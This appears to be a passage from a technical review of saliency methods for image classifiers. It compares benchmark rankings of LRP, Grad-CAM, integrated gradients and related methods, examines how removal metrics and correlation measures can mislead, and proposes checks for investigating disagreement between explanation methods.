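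### An LRP result that shouldn't happen

Duan and colleagues' formula for LRP is the ε-rule with a very small ε and the bias in the denominator. On a ReLU network, it gives the same map as gradient times input. The two methods should therefore tie in almost every case, but their scores differ by 2.54, which implies that gradient times input beat LRP about 93 per cent of the time.

The software must therefore have computed something else. Duan and colleagues don't name the LRP library they used, but it may have left out the biases, handled normalization layers differently or used another rule in some layers. LRP's fifth place is therefore not evidence about the ε-rule, let alone about the composites that most LRP users prefer. Their formula for Guided Grad-CAM doesn't match the standard method either. It multiplies each activation by its own positive gradient, without averaging, which is closer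 to LayerCAM.

The leaderboard also provides little evidence about class-activation methods, because it includes Guided Grad-CAM but not Grad-CAM. Within the region that Grad-CAM highlights, the order of the pixels in a Guided Grad-CAM map comes mostly from Guided Backpropagation. Outside that region the map is zero, so LeRF removes the pixels there in an arbitrary order.

### Certified maps

Anani and colleagues compared 12 methods on five ImageNet networks in 2025, and LRP did much better. They wanted maps that come with a guarantee of robustness, which they get as follows:

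1. Add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 to 100 copies of the image.
2. Compute a map for each copy and mark its top K per cent of pixels as important.
3. Certify a pixel as important if it is in the top K per cent for significantly more than 75 per cent of noisy copies, and as unimportant if it is outside it that often. Abstain otherwise.

A theorem on randomized smoothing guarantees that a certified pixel keeps its label under any change to the image with a Euclidean length below 0.15 × 0.674 = 0.10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of this length spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image alters each value by only 0.00026, less than a tenth of one brightness level in an ordinary image file. The guarantee covers the majority vote over noisy copies of the image, not the method's original map.

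With maps computed at the pixels, LRP and RISE had the most certified pixels, while gradient times input and integrated gradients had almost none. RISE covers the image with random masks (6,000 in this comparison) and averages the masks, weighting each by the network's output. When Anani and colleagues deleted the certified pixels on ResNet-18, confidence initially dropped most steeply for LRP and RISE and least for Grad-CAM.

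Grad-CAM failed when applied at the input because the only feature maps there are the red, green and blue channels. It gives each channel a single weight, so its map is a weighted mix of the photograph's colour channels. At the last layer, where people normally use it, Grad-CAM had the best certified score in the grid pointing game on ResNet-18.

The plain gradient shows the opposite pattern. At ResNet-18's last layer, it was among the methods with the most certified pixels, but it located the right photograph no better than chance. This happened because its maps were almost constant, which Anani and colleagues attribute to max-pooling. A simpler explanation for a ResNet is that the derivative at the last layer is the same at every position, so the map contains no information about location and noise can hardly change it.

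Certified location scores need similar care, because they count only certified pixels. Suppose a gradient map has 20 pixels certified as important, 19 of them in the right photograph, while an LRP map has 40,000, with 34,000 in the right one. The gradient map scores 0.95 and the LRP map 0.85, although the gradient map is almost empty. On the larger ResNets, the plain gradient and integrated gradients got some of the highest pixel-level location scores with almost nothing certified.

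LRP here is a composite that uses the ε-rule (ε = 0.25) in the fully connected layers and the positive-only rule in most convolutional layers. The positive-only rule produces maps that barely change when the class changes, so some of this robustness may come from that insensitivity. Stability benchmarks have a related problem, because a map can stay the same while what the network relies on changes. The *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (2026) reduces this risk by comparing maps only for pairs of images that the network assigns to the same class.

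### A cancer classifier

LRP and class-activation methods ranked in the reverse order in a hospital application. In *Beyond Occlusion*, Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025) looked for a faster replacement for occlusion maps in a system that detects prostate cancer in tissue slides. They had no method of their own to promote. Their classifier is a VGG-16 followed by global max-pooling (which keeps only the largest value of each feature map) and one linear layer.

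Under ROAD, with 10 to 50 per cent of pixels removed, CAM, Grad-CAM++ and HiResCAM clearly beat occlusion, which beat a composite LRP. The LRP maps came from the Captum library, with the αβ-rule replacing the library's γ-rule because the resulting maps looked sharper. Some of the class-activation methods' lead may come from their smoothness, since blurring alone tends to improve ROAD scores.

HiResCAM fell behind the other two class-activation methods as more pixels were removed, possibly because of the max-pooling. For example, if a feature map has the values 5, 4, 0 and 0 and a weight of 1, the logit is 5 and depends only on the first position. HiResCAM describes this original prediction exactly, giving 5, 0, 0 and 0, while CAM gives 5, 4, 0 and 0. When the first position is removed, the second becomes the maximum and the logit falls to 4. CAM already ranks that position next, but HiResCAM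 leaves the remaining three tied.

Krebs and colleagues nevertheless chose HiResCAM, partly because its maps agreed best with the occlusion maps that pathologists already found useful. Such agreement is a sensible criterion for replacing a familiar tool, but not for judging faithfulness, since the occlusion maps had scored worse than all three class-activation methods under ROAD. A pathologist who compared the two finalists found that CAM also detected patterns of healthy tissue and that HiResCAM produced many more false positives. The most important practical benefit was speed, as maps for all 87 slides took two hours instead of 3.3 days.

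### Fourteen baselines and ten metrics

The largest recent set of scores comes from a paper that proposes a competitor. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, trained a transformer to draw saliency maps directly from images. They compared it with 14 existing methods on ImageNet and on retinal scans, using ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 and the vision transformer DeiT. These are some average ranks over ten faithfulness metrics, where 1 is best and 15 worst:

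| Method | Retina, EfficientNet | Retina, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, EfficientNet | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Retina, DeiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 4.5 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 12.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 7.6 | 4.8 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 7.8 |
| Score-CAM | 7.9 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.2 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 8.6 |
| DeepLIFT | 7.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 8.4 | 5.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 10.0 | 7.4 | 7.8 | 8.3 | 5.0 |
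| Guided Backpropagation | 6.5 | 7.6 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 12.3 |
| Plain gradient | 11.0 | 12.8 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 13.2 |
| Gradient times input | 12.3 | 12.2 | 12.9 | 10.7 | 5.7 |

DeepFaith ranked first on every task. This is unsurprising, because Guo and colleagues used the same ten metrics to select its training maps and then trained it to predict how removing patches changes the output, which is what most of those metrics measure.

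Among the existing methods, LRP did best on three of the four tasks with convolutional networks and second best on the fourth. Gradient times input, which ranked first in Meta-Rank, was last or second to last on all four. On the transformer, the two methods swapped places. Guo and colleagues report the same swap for ImageNet on DeiT, but their detailed scores for that task repeat those for the retinal scans on EfficientNet, apparently by mistake.

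The averages also depend on how many of the ten metrics are versions of the same test. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the deletion score and the region perturbation score (AOPC) add up to about 0.74 for each of the 14 existing methods, presumably because one is the original confidence minus the other. A third metric measures almost the same curve, so the averages count one result three times.

Gradient times input also looks less weak on ResNet-50 when the metrics are considered separately. On deletion it ranked fifth of 15, just ahead of DeepFaith, and integrated gradients ranked first. Gradient times input had a poor average because it came last on all four metrics that correlate a map's values with changes in the output. On two of those, every method scored between −0.05 and 0.06, so the ranks depended on tiny differences.

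LIME and KernelSHAP estimate the importance of regions from altered copies of an image. Guo and colleagues divided each image into 196 patches but gave each method only ten samples, far too few to separate the patches' effects. KernelSHAP still ranked second, behind DeepFaith, on the retinal scans with DeiT, which casts some doubt on the metrics for that task.

### Comparisons among class-activation methods

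New class-activation methods usually perform best in the papers that introduce them. Eshghi and colleagues do not rank the variants together because the papers use incompatible tests, so they report results only within each paper's own set-up. In those separate tests, Relevance-CAM beats Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ in the shallow layers of ResNet-50, and LIFT-CAM, which takes its weights from a DeepLIFT approximation of Shapley values, beats both on insertion and deletion.

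ScoreCAM++ greatly reduces Score-CAM's average drop on VGG-19, mainly by passing the feature maps through a tanh function, which should make the important regions stand out. However, tanh also raises intermediate values relative to the maximum, so 0.5 becomes 0.61 after rescaling. Average drop improves when a map darkens less of the image, so part of the gain could come from brighter maps rather than better-placed ones.

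Khadka and colleagues tested their method, DD-CAM, against seven other class-activation methods on 2,000 ImageNet images, using six convolutional networks and two transformers. DD-CAM scored best in 15 of 18 faithfulness evaluations. On 1,000 chest X-rays, its overlap with radiologists' annotations was 45 per cent higher than that of the best competing method. The tests are broad, but independent researchers would need to repeat them to confirm the margin, because authors tune their own method more carefully than its rivals and choose the metrics.

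Guo and colleagues have no stake in how the older variants rank, so their scores for them are more useful. On the four tasks with convolutional networks, Score-CAM did better than Grad-CAM on two and worse on two, although it takes far more computation. Grad-CAM did better than Grad-CAM++ on three of the four.

### Which orderings recur

The table brings these comparisons together. For DeepFaith, it leaves out the proposed method and ranks only the baselines.

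| Study | Network and images | Metric | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Six networks, four datasets | Accuracy under MoRF and LeRF | Gradient times input | Deconvolution |
| Anani and colleagues, maps at the pixels | ResNet-18, ImageNet | Deletion of certified pixels | Composite LRP, RISE | Grad-CAM |
| Anani and colleagues, maps at the last layer | ResNet-18, ImageNet | Certified grid pointing game | Grad-CAM | Plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation |
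| Krebs and colleagues | VGG-16 with max-pooling, tissue slides | ROAD | CAM, Grad-CAM++ | Composite LRP |
| Guo and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Mean of ten metrics | LRP | Occlusion |
| Guo and colleagues | EfficientNet-B0, ImageNet | Mean of ten metrics | LRP | Gradient times input |
| Guo and colleagues | ResNet-50, retina | Mean of ten metrics | Integrated gradients | Plain gradient |
| Guo and colleagues | DeiT, retina | Mean of ten metrics | KernelSHAP | Plain gradient |
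| Eshghi and colleagues, on Relevance-CAM | ResNet-50, shallow layers | Average drop and increase | Relevance-CAM | Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ (the baselines) |
| Khadka and colleagues | Eight networks, ImageNet | 18 faithfulness evaluations | DD-CAM | Seven older variants |

No method ranks first on every model and dataset, but integrated gradients usually beats the plain gradient. Judging by the Meta-Rank scores, it did so in about 89 per cent of cases, and Guo and colleagues found that it did better on all six image tasks. The main exception is the 2018 ROAR experiment, in which neither method did better than random when pixels were ranked by signed values.

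On convolutional networks, Grad-CAM computed at the last layer usually beats gradient maps computed at the pixels. It ranked above the plain gradient and gradient times input on all four of Guo and colleagues' convolutional tasks, and it was generally the best of the saliency methods compared with radiologists on chest X-rays. Its advantage over integrated gradients is less reliable, since integrated gradients did better on ResNet-50 in the tests with cartoon birds.

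Results conflict on how LRP ranks against gradient times input and against class-activation methods. Gradient times input beats LRP in Meta-Rank but loses to it in the other two comparisons that include both. Class-activation methods beat LRP on tissue slides but lose to it in Guo and colleagues' tests. These studies use the name LRP for different procedures: a rule described as the ε-rule that doesn't behave like it, a composite dominated by the positive-only rule, a composite with the αβ-rule, and a γ-rule with γ = 0.25. The treatment of signs can also affect the rankings, since Yang and colleagues found that taking absolute values alone can improve a gradient method's score. Settling either ordering would require testing the same LRP rule, with the same treatment of signs, on several networks and under several metrics.

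## Why related methods get similar maps and similar scores

Two saliency methods that keep landing next to each other in a ranking may be the same method under two names. They may also draw very different maps that happen to get the same score. Similarity has at least five causes, and each has its own test:

| Cause | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Identical formulas | Grad-CAM and HiResCAM at ResNet-50's last layer | Subtract one raw map from the other, then repeat at an earlier layer, where the proof no longer holds |
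| A shared factor | Gradient times input and integrated gradients, which both multiply by the image | Replace the gradients with random numbers and see whether the products still look alike |
| Information lost on the way back | The positive-only rule and the αβ-rule with α = 2 | Explain a different class and see whether the maps change |
| A shared coarse grid | Grad-CAM and Score-CAM | Compare the 7 by 7 grids before enlargement, with random grids as a control |
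| A blunt metric | Maps with different signs but the same order of pixels | Compare the maps themselves instead of their scores |

If two formulas are identical, their raw maps differ only by rounding errors and perhaps a constant factor, so a correlation of 0.99 isn't enough to show that they match. Subtracting one map from the other could have caught the anomaly in Meta-Rank, where the ε-rule and gradient times input got very different scores although they should produce the same map.

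Enlarging a coarse grid adds pixels but no evidence. The correlation between two unrelated grids of 49 random values is typically within about 0.14 of zero, compared with about 0.004 for two unrelated maps of 50,176 independent pixels. A correlation of 0.2 between two Grad-CAM-style maps could therefore easily be chance, however many pixels the enlarged maps have.

### Removal metrics use only the order of pixels

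A removal test uses a map's values only to rank the pixels. Doubling every value, adding a constant, or squaring a map without negative values therefore leaves the order and the score unchanged. This applies to MoRF, LeRF, insertion, deletion and ROAD, and to ROAR apart from the randomness of retraining. Sarpong and Commey accordingly list insertion and deletion as measures of "ordering quality". Taking absolute values, however, can change the order, and capping the largest values creates ties that the software has to break.

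The small network S = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) shows what a removal test can miss. At x = (2, 1) its output is 5. Setting the first pixel to zero lowers the output to 1, setting the second to zero raises it to 6, and setting both to zero gives 0. Gradient times input draws the map (6, −1) and the positive-only rule draws (4, 1). A third map, (4, 0), is what integrated gradients gives when one hidden unit has a small negative bias. Here are the scores of all three maps on the network without the bias:

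| Map | MoRF outputs | LeRF outputs | Predicted falls (first, second, both) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, −1) | 5, 1, 0 | 5, 6, 0 | 6, −1, 5 | 1.33 |
| (4, 0) | 5, 1, 0 | 5, 6, 0 | 4, 0, 4 | 0.67 |
| (4, 1) | 5, 1, 0 | 5, 6, 0 | 4, 1, 5 | 1.33 |
| Actual falls | | | 4, −1, 5 | |

All three maps rank the first pixel highest, so they score the same under both orders of removal. But one map marks the second pixel as evidence against the class, another marks it as irrelevant, and the third marks it as evidence for the class. Only the map that marks it as evidence against the class is right, since removing that pixel raises the output.

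The last column is infidelity, averaged over the three possible removals. It depends on the maps' values and singles out (4, 0), but it gives the same score to the two maps with opposite signs for the second pixel. They tie because one is 2 too high on the first pixel and the other is 2 too high on the second. Telling them apart requires removing each pixel alone and checking the sign of the change.

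Two pixels can be ranked in only two orders, so ties between methods are unsurprising. The pixels of a photograph can be ranked in vastly more, but most evaluations discard much of that ranking.

### Blocks, blurring and averages

Suppose two methods draw these maps of a row of six pixels:

- Map P: 4, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0
- Map Q: 0, 4, 0, 4, 0, 0

The two maps never highlight the same pixel, and their Pearson correlation is −0.5. If a test removes pixels in blocks of two and ranks the blocks by their totals, those totals are 4, 4, 0 for both maps, so both must get the same score. Blurring has a similar but weaker effect. Replacing each value with the average of itself and its two neighbours (counting values beyond the ends as zero) raises the correlation to 0.42. Rao and colleagues found a similar effect on real maps, where blurring integrated gradients brought its scores much closer to Grad-CAM's.

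Summing over blocks loses even more information when a map is signed, because positive and negative values cancel. A block that contains +5 and −5 has the same total as a blank one, although the network may depend heavily on both pixels.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026) tested Grad-CAM, Score-CAM, integrated gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP on networks that detect malaria in images of blood cells. They inserted and deleted patches of 16 by 16 pixels on 100 images, and all four methods beat a random order on all three convolutional networks. This result supports the methods' choice of patches, but because each patch contains 256 pixels, it doesn't show whether the fine detail in an integrated gradients map is correct. That detail is the main reason to prefer integrated gradients to Grad-CAM.

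Averaging over images can then hide whatever differences are left. These are invented deletion scores, where lower is better:

| Image | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Mean | 0.475 | 0.462 | 0.475 |

On every image, A is nearly the same as B and differs from C by 0.10, even though A and C have the same mean and B has a different one.

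### Telling a tie from a small gap

Method B beats A on all six images, by 0.01 or 0.02. Comparing only the two means and their spreads would hide this, because each method's scores vary between images with a standard deviation of about 0.28. A paired test uses the difference on each image, so the variation that both methods share is removed. If A and B were equally good, the chance of one winning all six times would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3 per cent. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test gives the same figure here.

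Pairing scores by image can make a small gap between two methods much easier to detect. The variance of the difference between two scores is σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B, where σ_A and σ_B are their standard deviations and ρ is their correlation across images. If both standard deviations are 0.2 and ρ is 0.995, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.02. On 100 images, a mean gap of 0.01 would be five standard errors in a paired comparison and about a third of one in an unpaired comparison.

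A paired test that finds no significant difference doesn't establish a tie, because there may be too few images to detect a difference. To claim a tie, one should decide in advance how small a mean difference is negligible and check that its whole confidence interval lies within that margin. With a margin of 0.01, an interval from −0.004 to 0.003 supports a tie, while one from −0.05 to 0.06 is inconclusive. Methods with tied means can still differ on individual images, as A and C do, so the spread of the differences should also be reported.

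Kanamugire and Djoumessi describe a suitable procedure for comparing more than two methods, though they use it on classifiers. A Friedman test first checks whether the methods' ranks differ. If they do, Wilcoxon tests compare each pair of methods, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of comparisons. Four methods form six pairs, so a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.0083. Kanamugire and Djoumessi had only five scores per classifier, one for each split of the training data, and with five paired scores a two-sided Wilcoxon test can't give a p-value below 0.0625. Saliency benchmarks can use more paired scores, since every test image provides a pair.

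But those pairs should be independent. Crops from one microscope slide share the same staining and focus, so treating them as separate images makes a gap look more certain than it is.

### How closely the maps agree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had seen explanation methods contradict each other on the same prediction. Almost all of them thought the raw values of different methods could not be compared. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. The paper therefore measures agreement in six ways, including the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, the share that also have the same rank, and the Spearman correlation.

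On tabular data about criminal defendants and loan applicants, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. Agreement was weaker for every combination across these two pairs. The first pair are local attribution methods, which measure a slope, and the second are global methods, which measure a contribution, so much of the disagreement comes from comparing different quantities.

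Results for images varied far more. In *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation*, Bitew, Almaw and colleagues (2026) explained the predictions of six combined networks. The table adds their measurements.

| Study | Methods | Spearman | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues, ResNet-18, pixels | Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad | 0.001 | – |
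| Krishna and colleagues, ResNet-18, segments | LIME and KernelSHAP | 0.90 | – |
| Bitew and colleagues, six networks | Grad-CAM and LIME | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Bitew and colleagues, six networks | Grad-CAM and SHAP | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Bitew and colleagues, six networks | LIME and SHAP | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Sarpong and Commey summarize the 2022 study with a median correlation below 0.5, which doesn't show this range. LIME and KernelSHAP are closely related because both fit linear models. Here they ranked only the segments that annotators had outlined in each of 1,449 photographs, and with a handful of segments, there are few ways for the rankings to differ.

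The signed correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad could be close to zero even if both methods computed exactly the same average gradient, so the near-zero result needn't mean that one of them is broken. Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the pixel's value and the baseline. If preprocessing centres pixel values on zero and the baseline is zero, that difference is negative about half the time, which flips the sign of the gradient more or less at random.

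Bitew and colleagues kept the top quarter of each map before computing IoU, so two random maps would score about 0.14. The three pairs averaged 0.58, which means that about 73 per cent of each highlighted area is shared. That is well above chance, but the remaining differences are large enough for two maps to suggest different explanations. Bitew and colleagues acknowledge that some of the disagreement may be noise, because they gave LIME only 100 altered copies per image.

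Kanamugire and Djoumessi mapped where methods differ. Grad-CAM and Score-CAM differed over whole regions, such as the edge of the parasite, while integrated gradients and SHAP differed in scattered specks. The SHAP version they used averages integrated gradients over many baselines, so even closely related methods can differ at individual pixels. The difference maps can't show which pair agrees better, because they mark pixels where the difference is more than one standard deviation above the mean difference, and that threshold shrinks along with the differences.

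### Baselines as a cause of disagreement

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, attribute most of the disagreement to baselines. They simulated tabular data with known effects, trained dense networks on it, and compared each method's values with the true effects.

The function f = x₁ + x₂ shows how the baseline can change which feature ranks first. At the input (1.5, 2.2), integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives (1.5, 2.2), so the second feature ranks first. If the baseline is instead the average input, (0, 2), the map is (1.5, 0.2) and the order reverses. But the two baselines' values for the second feature differ by exactly 2 on every input, so their correlation across inputs is 1. Koenen and Wright found the same combination in real data, where many methods' values for a feature rose and fell together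 across people, but the methods disagreed on how to rank the features for a given person.

Most methods in the simulations agreed when inputs were centred on zero and categories had standard encodings. The exceptions were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and the αβ-rule. The simulated features were independent and their effects added together. In photographs, neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and networks combine them into shapes, so baselines probably explain less of the disagreement than they did in the simulations.

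### When Pearson and Spearman differ

Pearson correlation depends mostly on the few pixels with extreme values, while Spearman correlation gives every pixel's rank the same weight, so the two can give different results for speckled maps.

If two maps of 10,000 pixels have the value 100 at the same 100 pixels and unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 1 everywhere else, their Pearson correlation is 0.99 and their Spearman correlation is 0.03. If the maps instead contain identical noise, except that each has ten pixels with the value 100 in different places, the Pearson correlation is 0.09 and the Spearman correlation is above 0.99.

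In the first case, the heatmaps look the same and a short MoRF test would score them alike, so Pearson correlation is the better guide. In the second, the brightest spots are in different places, which Spearman correlation doesn't show. Reporting both correlations and the overlap of the top few per cent of pixels would reveal either problem.

IoU can contradict correlation as well. Elangovan and Ting compared maps from before and after fine-tuning on 2,430 chest X-rays, to find out which networks have stable explanations:

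| Network | LayerCAM, IoU | LayerCAM, Pearson | Grad-CAM++, IoU | Grad-CAM++, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

The paper emphasizes that the two saliency methods rank the networks differently by IoU and calls this a complete reversal, although only the top two networks swap places. The choice of similarity measure matters more, because for both methods ranking by Pearson correlation exactly reverses the IoU ranking. ResNet50V2 is therefore either the least or the most stable network, depending on the measure.

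The threshold may explain the overlap between masks. Each mask keeps every pixel above 20 per cent of the scale, so a diffuse map produces a large mask. Two unrelated masks that each cover 80 per cent of an image have an expected IoU of 0.67.

### Whether agreement is evidence

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a network did or didn't use a bird's beak, and that a saliency map highlights the beak 80 per cent of the time if the network used it and 40 per cent of the time if it didn't. One map highlighting the beak raises the probability that the network used it to 67 per cent, and four independent ones would raise it to 94 per cent. But if the four maps come from CAM, Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM on ResNet-50, they are identical, so the probability stays at 67 per cent.

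Methods with different formulas can also share a weakness. In Koenen and Wright's simulations, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad behaved alike, and both were nearly useless for measuring how much a continuous feature contributed to a given prediction. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT also behaved alike, but their values were accurate with a suitable baseline. Agreement between two methods therefore didn't indicate whether they were accurate.

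The gradient methods were still excellent at identifying which features the model used at all, often better than integrated gradients. The two groups could therefore disagree without either having failed, because they measured different things. *GRANITE* (2026) gives another example, a model in which one feature has a purely linear effect. The value assigned to that feature depends on whether the absent features are filled in independently or in line with their correlations. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out that even a single method can produce such disagreements when its settings change.

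Bitew and colleagues present evidence that agreement between methods helps identify correct predictions. Their classifier's accuracy rose from 73.8 per cent when no method supported a prediction to 89.5 per cent when all three did. These figures include images used for training, but on 60 held-out images, predictions with at least two supporting methods were 7.3 percentage points more accurate than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 11.8). The number of supporting methods also predicted errors slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did.

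However, a method "supports" a prediction in this study only if its map overlaps enough with the parasite that an annotator marked. If three methods all highlighted the same stain instead, none would count as support. The result therefore concerns location, and someone would have to mark the parasite on a new patient's slide before computing the count. Parasite size may also affect the result, because each map highlights a quarter of the crop and can't reach the required IoU of 0.5 if the parasite fills less than an eighth or more than half of the crop. A correct diagnosis also doesn't prove that the map is faithful.

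Agreement is even weaker evidence if someone has optimized for it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to a network's training objective. This may make the network easier to work with, but high agreement afterwards mainly shows that the training worked.

### A protocol for investigating disagreement

Practitioners have little to go on when methods conflict. Krishna and colleagues asked 14 people who had met such conflicts at work how they resolved them. Seven had personal rules of thumb, such as preferring the newer method, five had no answer, and two used some measure of fidelity. Sarpong and Commey propose a more systematic approach:

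1. Check that both methods explain the same output, such as the logit, and use the same units, such as pixels or segments.
2. Compare their baselines and how they treat absent features.
3. Measure each method's approximation error by running it again with a larger computing budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if everything in the first three steps matches.

The checks on output, units and computing budget take little effort and would prevent many false alarms. They would stop anyone from comparing the 0.90 for segments with the 0.001 for pixels, and would show how much of LIME's disagreement with other methods is sampling noise.

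The principle behind the protocol goes too far, because disagreement between methods can also reflect the model. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between methods with different baselines, paths or treatments of absence "reflects the choices, not the model". But for a linear model and a baseline of zero, gradient times input and integrated gradients always agree. If they differ, the network's slope must have changed somewhere between the baseline and the image. For example, at x = 2 they give 0 and 1 respectively for the saturated function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), because its slope drops from 1 to 0 at x = 1.

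A disagreement that remains after all the checks may also reveal nothing about the network's behaviour. Sundararajan and colleagues describe two networks that compute the same function. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT agree on one and disagree on the other, although the output, units and baseline match and there is no approximation error. Comparing the formulas and the software's exact rules, including how it handles biases, would be a useful extra check.

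The protocol also does nothing when methods agree. It would miss two propagation rules that ignore the class, or two copies of Grad-CAM under different names. Subtracting the raw maps would reveal the copies, and explaining a second class would reveal the rules that ignore the class. These checks take a few more backward passes.
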